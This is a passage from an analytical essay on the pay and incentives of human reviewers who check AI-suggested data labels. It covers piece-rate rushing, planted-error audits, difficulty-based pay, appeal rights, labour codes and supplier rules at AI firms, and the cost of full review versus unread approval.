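A vendor could also hide the AI's label on a random tenth of the items. If those items take 50% longer, the total time rises by 5%, and the client gets an estimate of the AI's error rate from people who haven't seen its answers. Hiding those labels wouldn't give reviewers any reason to be more careful with the rest.

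### Paying another person for the repair

A reviewer who notices an error may approve the label anyway because correcting it takes a minute. If somebody else corrects the errors, the reviewer only has to flag the label. Finding errors would still take just as long, though, so under per-item pay a reviewer would still earn about five times as much by approving everything as by checking each label.

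Whoever makes the repair has to read the item again. If that takes 25 seconds, and the reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 2% of the correct labels, the extra reading adds an average of about 1.3 seconds per item, or 5%.

Holmstrom and Milgrom's model supports this kind of split. They recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, with strong incentives only for the first. A vendor could pay per repair, because it can inspect a repaired label, and pay by the hour for the search for errors. They also caution that some jobs can't be fully divided this way, because a worker may always be able to trade attention to detail for speed, as a reviewer who only flags errors can still do by skimming.

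*The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* reports the closest test of splitting the work, in which MTurk workers drew boxes around the faces in photographs. Accuracy was 71.7% when some workers marked the faces with points and others drew the boxes, and 73.7% when one person did both. That difference could be due to chance, but the average time rose from 183 seconds to 614 when the work was split.

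The same researchers also tried letting workers build on one another's boxes. Each worker could add up to three boxes, adjust the existing ones or declare the image finished, and earned 8 cents whichever they chose. Accuracy fell to 55.6%. The researchers suspected that some workers had misunderstood the task and declared images finished too early. Reviewing under per-item pay is similar, because the easiest choice earns as much as any other.

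### What the client and the vendor would have to agree

Paying reviewers by the hour doesn't remove the incentive to rush if the client still pays the vendor per label. Suppose the client pays 11 cents for each reviewed label and the vendor pays reviewers $14.40 an hour. If reviewers take 27.4 seconds per label, their wages use up the whole fee. If the vendor sets a target of 15 seconds, it keeps 5 cents per label. The client therefore has to pay for review time, test the results, or preferably do both.

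Reviewers should have more time for harder items. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a guide to measuring agreement between annotators, recommends hourly rates based on observed completion times, more pay for complex items and no excessive time caps. Checking Meta's food pictures, for example, took more than twice as long when the named food was present, so a single time limit could give reviewers too little time on the pictures where they had masks to check.

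Estimating difficulty in advance is hard. Lim and colleagues cite earlier work in which flat rates based on estimated times overpaid workers by 168% in one case and underpaid them by 16% in another. In their own study of image labels, they identified the images that needed more time by comparing several people's answers. A vendor could similarly start with a short time limit and extend it for items on which reviewers disagree.

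Pricing by difficulty can also lower accuracy if workers choose their own items. In the face-labeling study, accuracy fell from 73.7% to 69.1% when the pay for each photograph depended on its exact number of faces instead of two broad price bands. Workers chose the best-paid photographs first. A vendor can prevent this by assigning the items itself.

The acceptance terms matter as much as the price. If the AI is right 96% of the time, a client that accepts any batch with at least 95% accuracy would accept the AI's labels without any review. The client could instead plant 100 errors in each batch and require reviewers to correct at least 75. A vendor whose reviewers correct 80% of errors would pass about 91% of the time, and one whose reviewers correct 65% would pass about 2% of the time. The terms also need to limit how many correct labels reviewers wrongly flag as errors. The client should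 plant the errors itself, because a vendor that knew where they were could pass by checking only those labels.

Reviewers also need protection when they dispute an AI-suggested label and are overruled. Joan Kinyua, president of the Data Labelers Association in Kenya, said at a webinar covered in WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI* that annotators can work long hours and receive nothing if they fail the quality check. Under such a rule, a reviewer who makes a debatable correction risks losing much more than the pay for one item.

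*CrossNews-UA* (2025), which compared news articles in several languages, offers a better model. Annotators earned 26 cents for each accepted assignment and could appeal rejections. Those who disagreed with the majority still earned 15 cents if their comments were valid and followed the instructions. Requiring a valid comment for this payment avoids the problem Ho and colleagues found, where guaranteed pay for minimal work made people less thorough.

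### Labor codes and supplier rules

Current labor standards deal more with wages and working conditions than with the time allowed per label. In October 2025, Rojas reported in *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain* that the Data Labelers Association was about to publish a code of conduct for labeling platforms. The association was seeking employment contracts with "equitable pay", freedom of association, the right to take breaks, and psychological support for people who see harmful content. Fairwork, a labor research group, rates platforms on fair pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation.

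A secure contract would make it less risky for a reviewer to work slowly or challenge an auditor, but it wouldn't guarantee enough time to check each label.

AI developers' rules for their suppliers have the same gap, at least as the companies described them to Rojas. Anthropic said it requires pay of at least $16 an hour for data labelers. OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair compensation and workplace safety. Google said it has a code of conduct for subcontractors and audits them, but that GlobalLogic, as the employer, is responsible for its workers' employment conditions.

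A vendor could pay $16 an hour and still set a 15-second target. In the example, each label would cost 6.7 cents in wages, and the reviewer would have to approve more than half of the labels unread. Giving the reviewer enough time to check every label fully would raise the cost to 12.2 cents per label. A minimum wage without a minimum review time therefore gives the vendor a stronger reason to shorten the target.

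European law might put more pressure on clients. The sociologist Antonio Casilli told the WageIndicator webinar that the EU's Due Diligence Directive makes large companies responsible for working conditions throughout their supply chains. But Rojas reported that member states were questioning the directive.

### Whether the extra time is worth paying for

Clients can reasonably object to the cost. In the example, full checking costs $1,096 per 10,000 labels, compared with $200 for approving them unread. The extra $896 comes to $2.24 for each error removed, or about $20 if the AI gets only 0.4% of labels wrong. Reviewers may also work more slowly without a piece rate, as Safelite's installers did. For some tasks, such as recognizing an image at a glance, longer time limits would improve the labels only slightly.

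But unread approvals remove no errors, so the $200 spent on them is wasted. The same money would pay for proper checks of about 1,825 labels. If the client chose them at random, reviewers would remove about 73 of the 400 errors. If the client could use the AI's confidence scores to find a group of labels with a 20% error rate, reviewers could check about 1,350 of them for $200 and remove 270 errors. The client should still check some high-confidence labels and record the rest as unreviewed.
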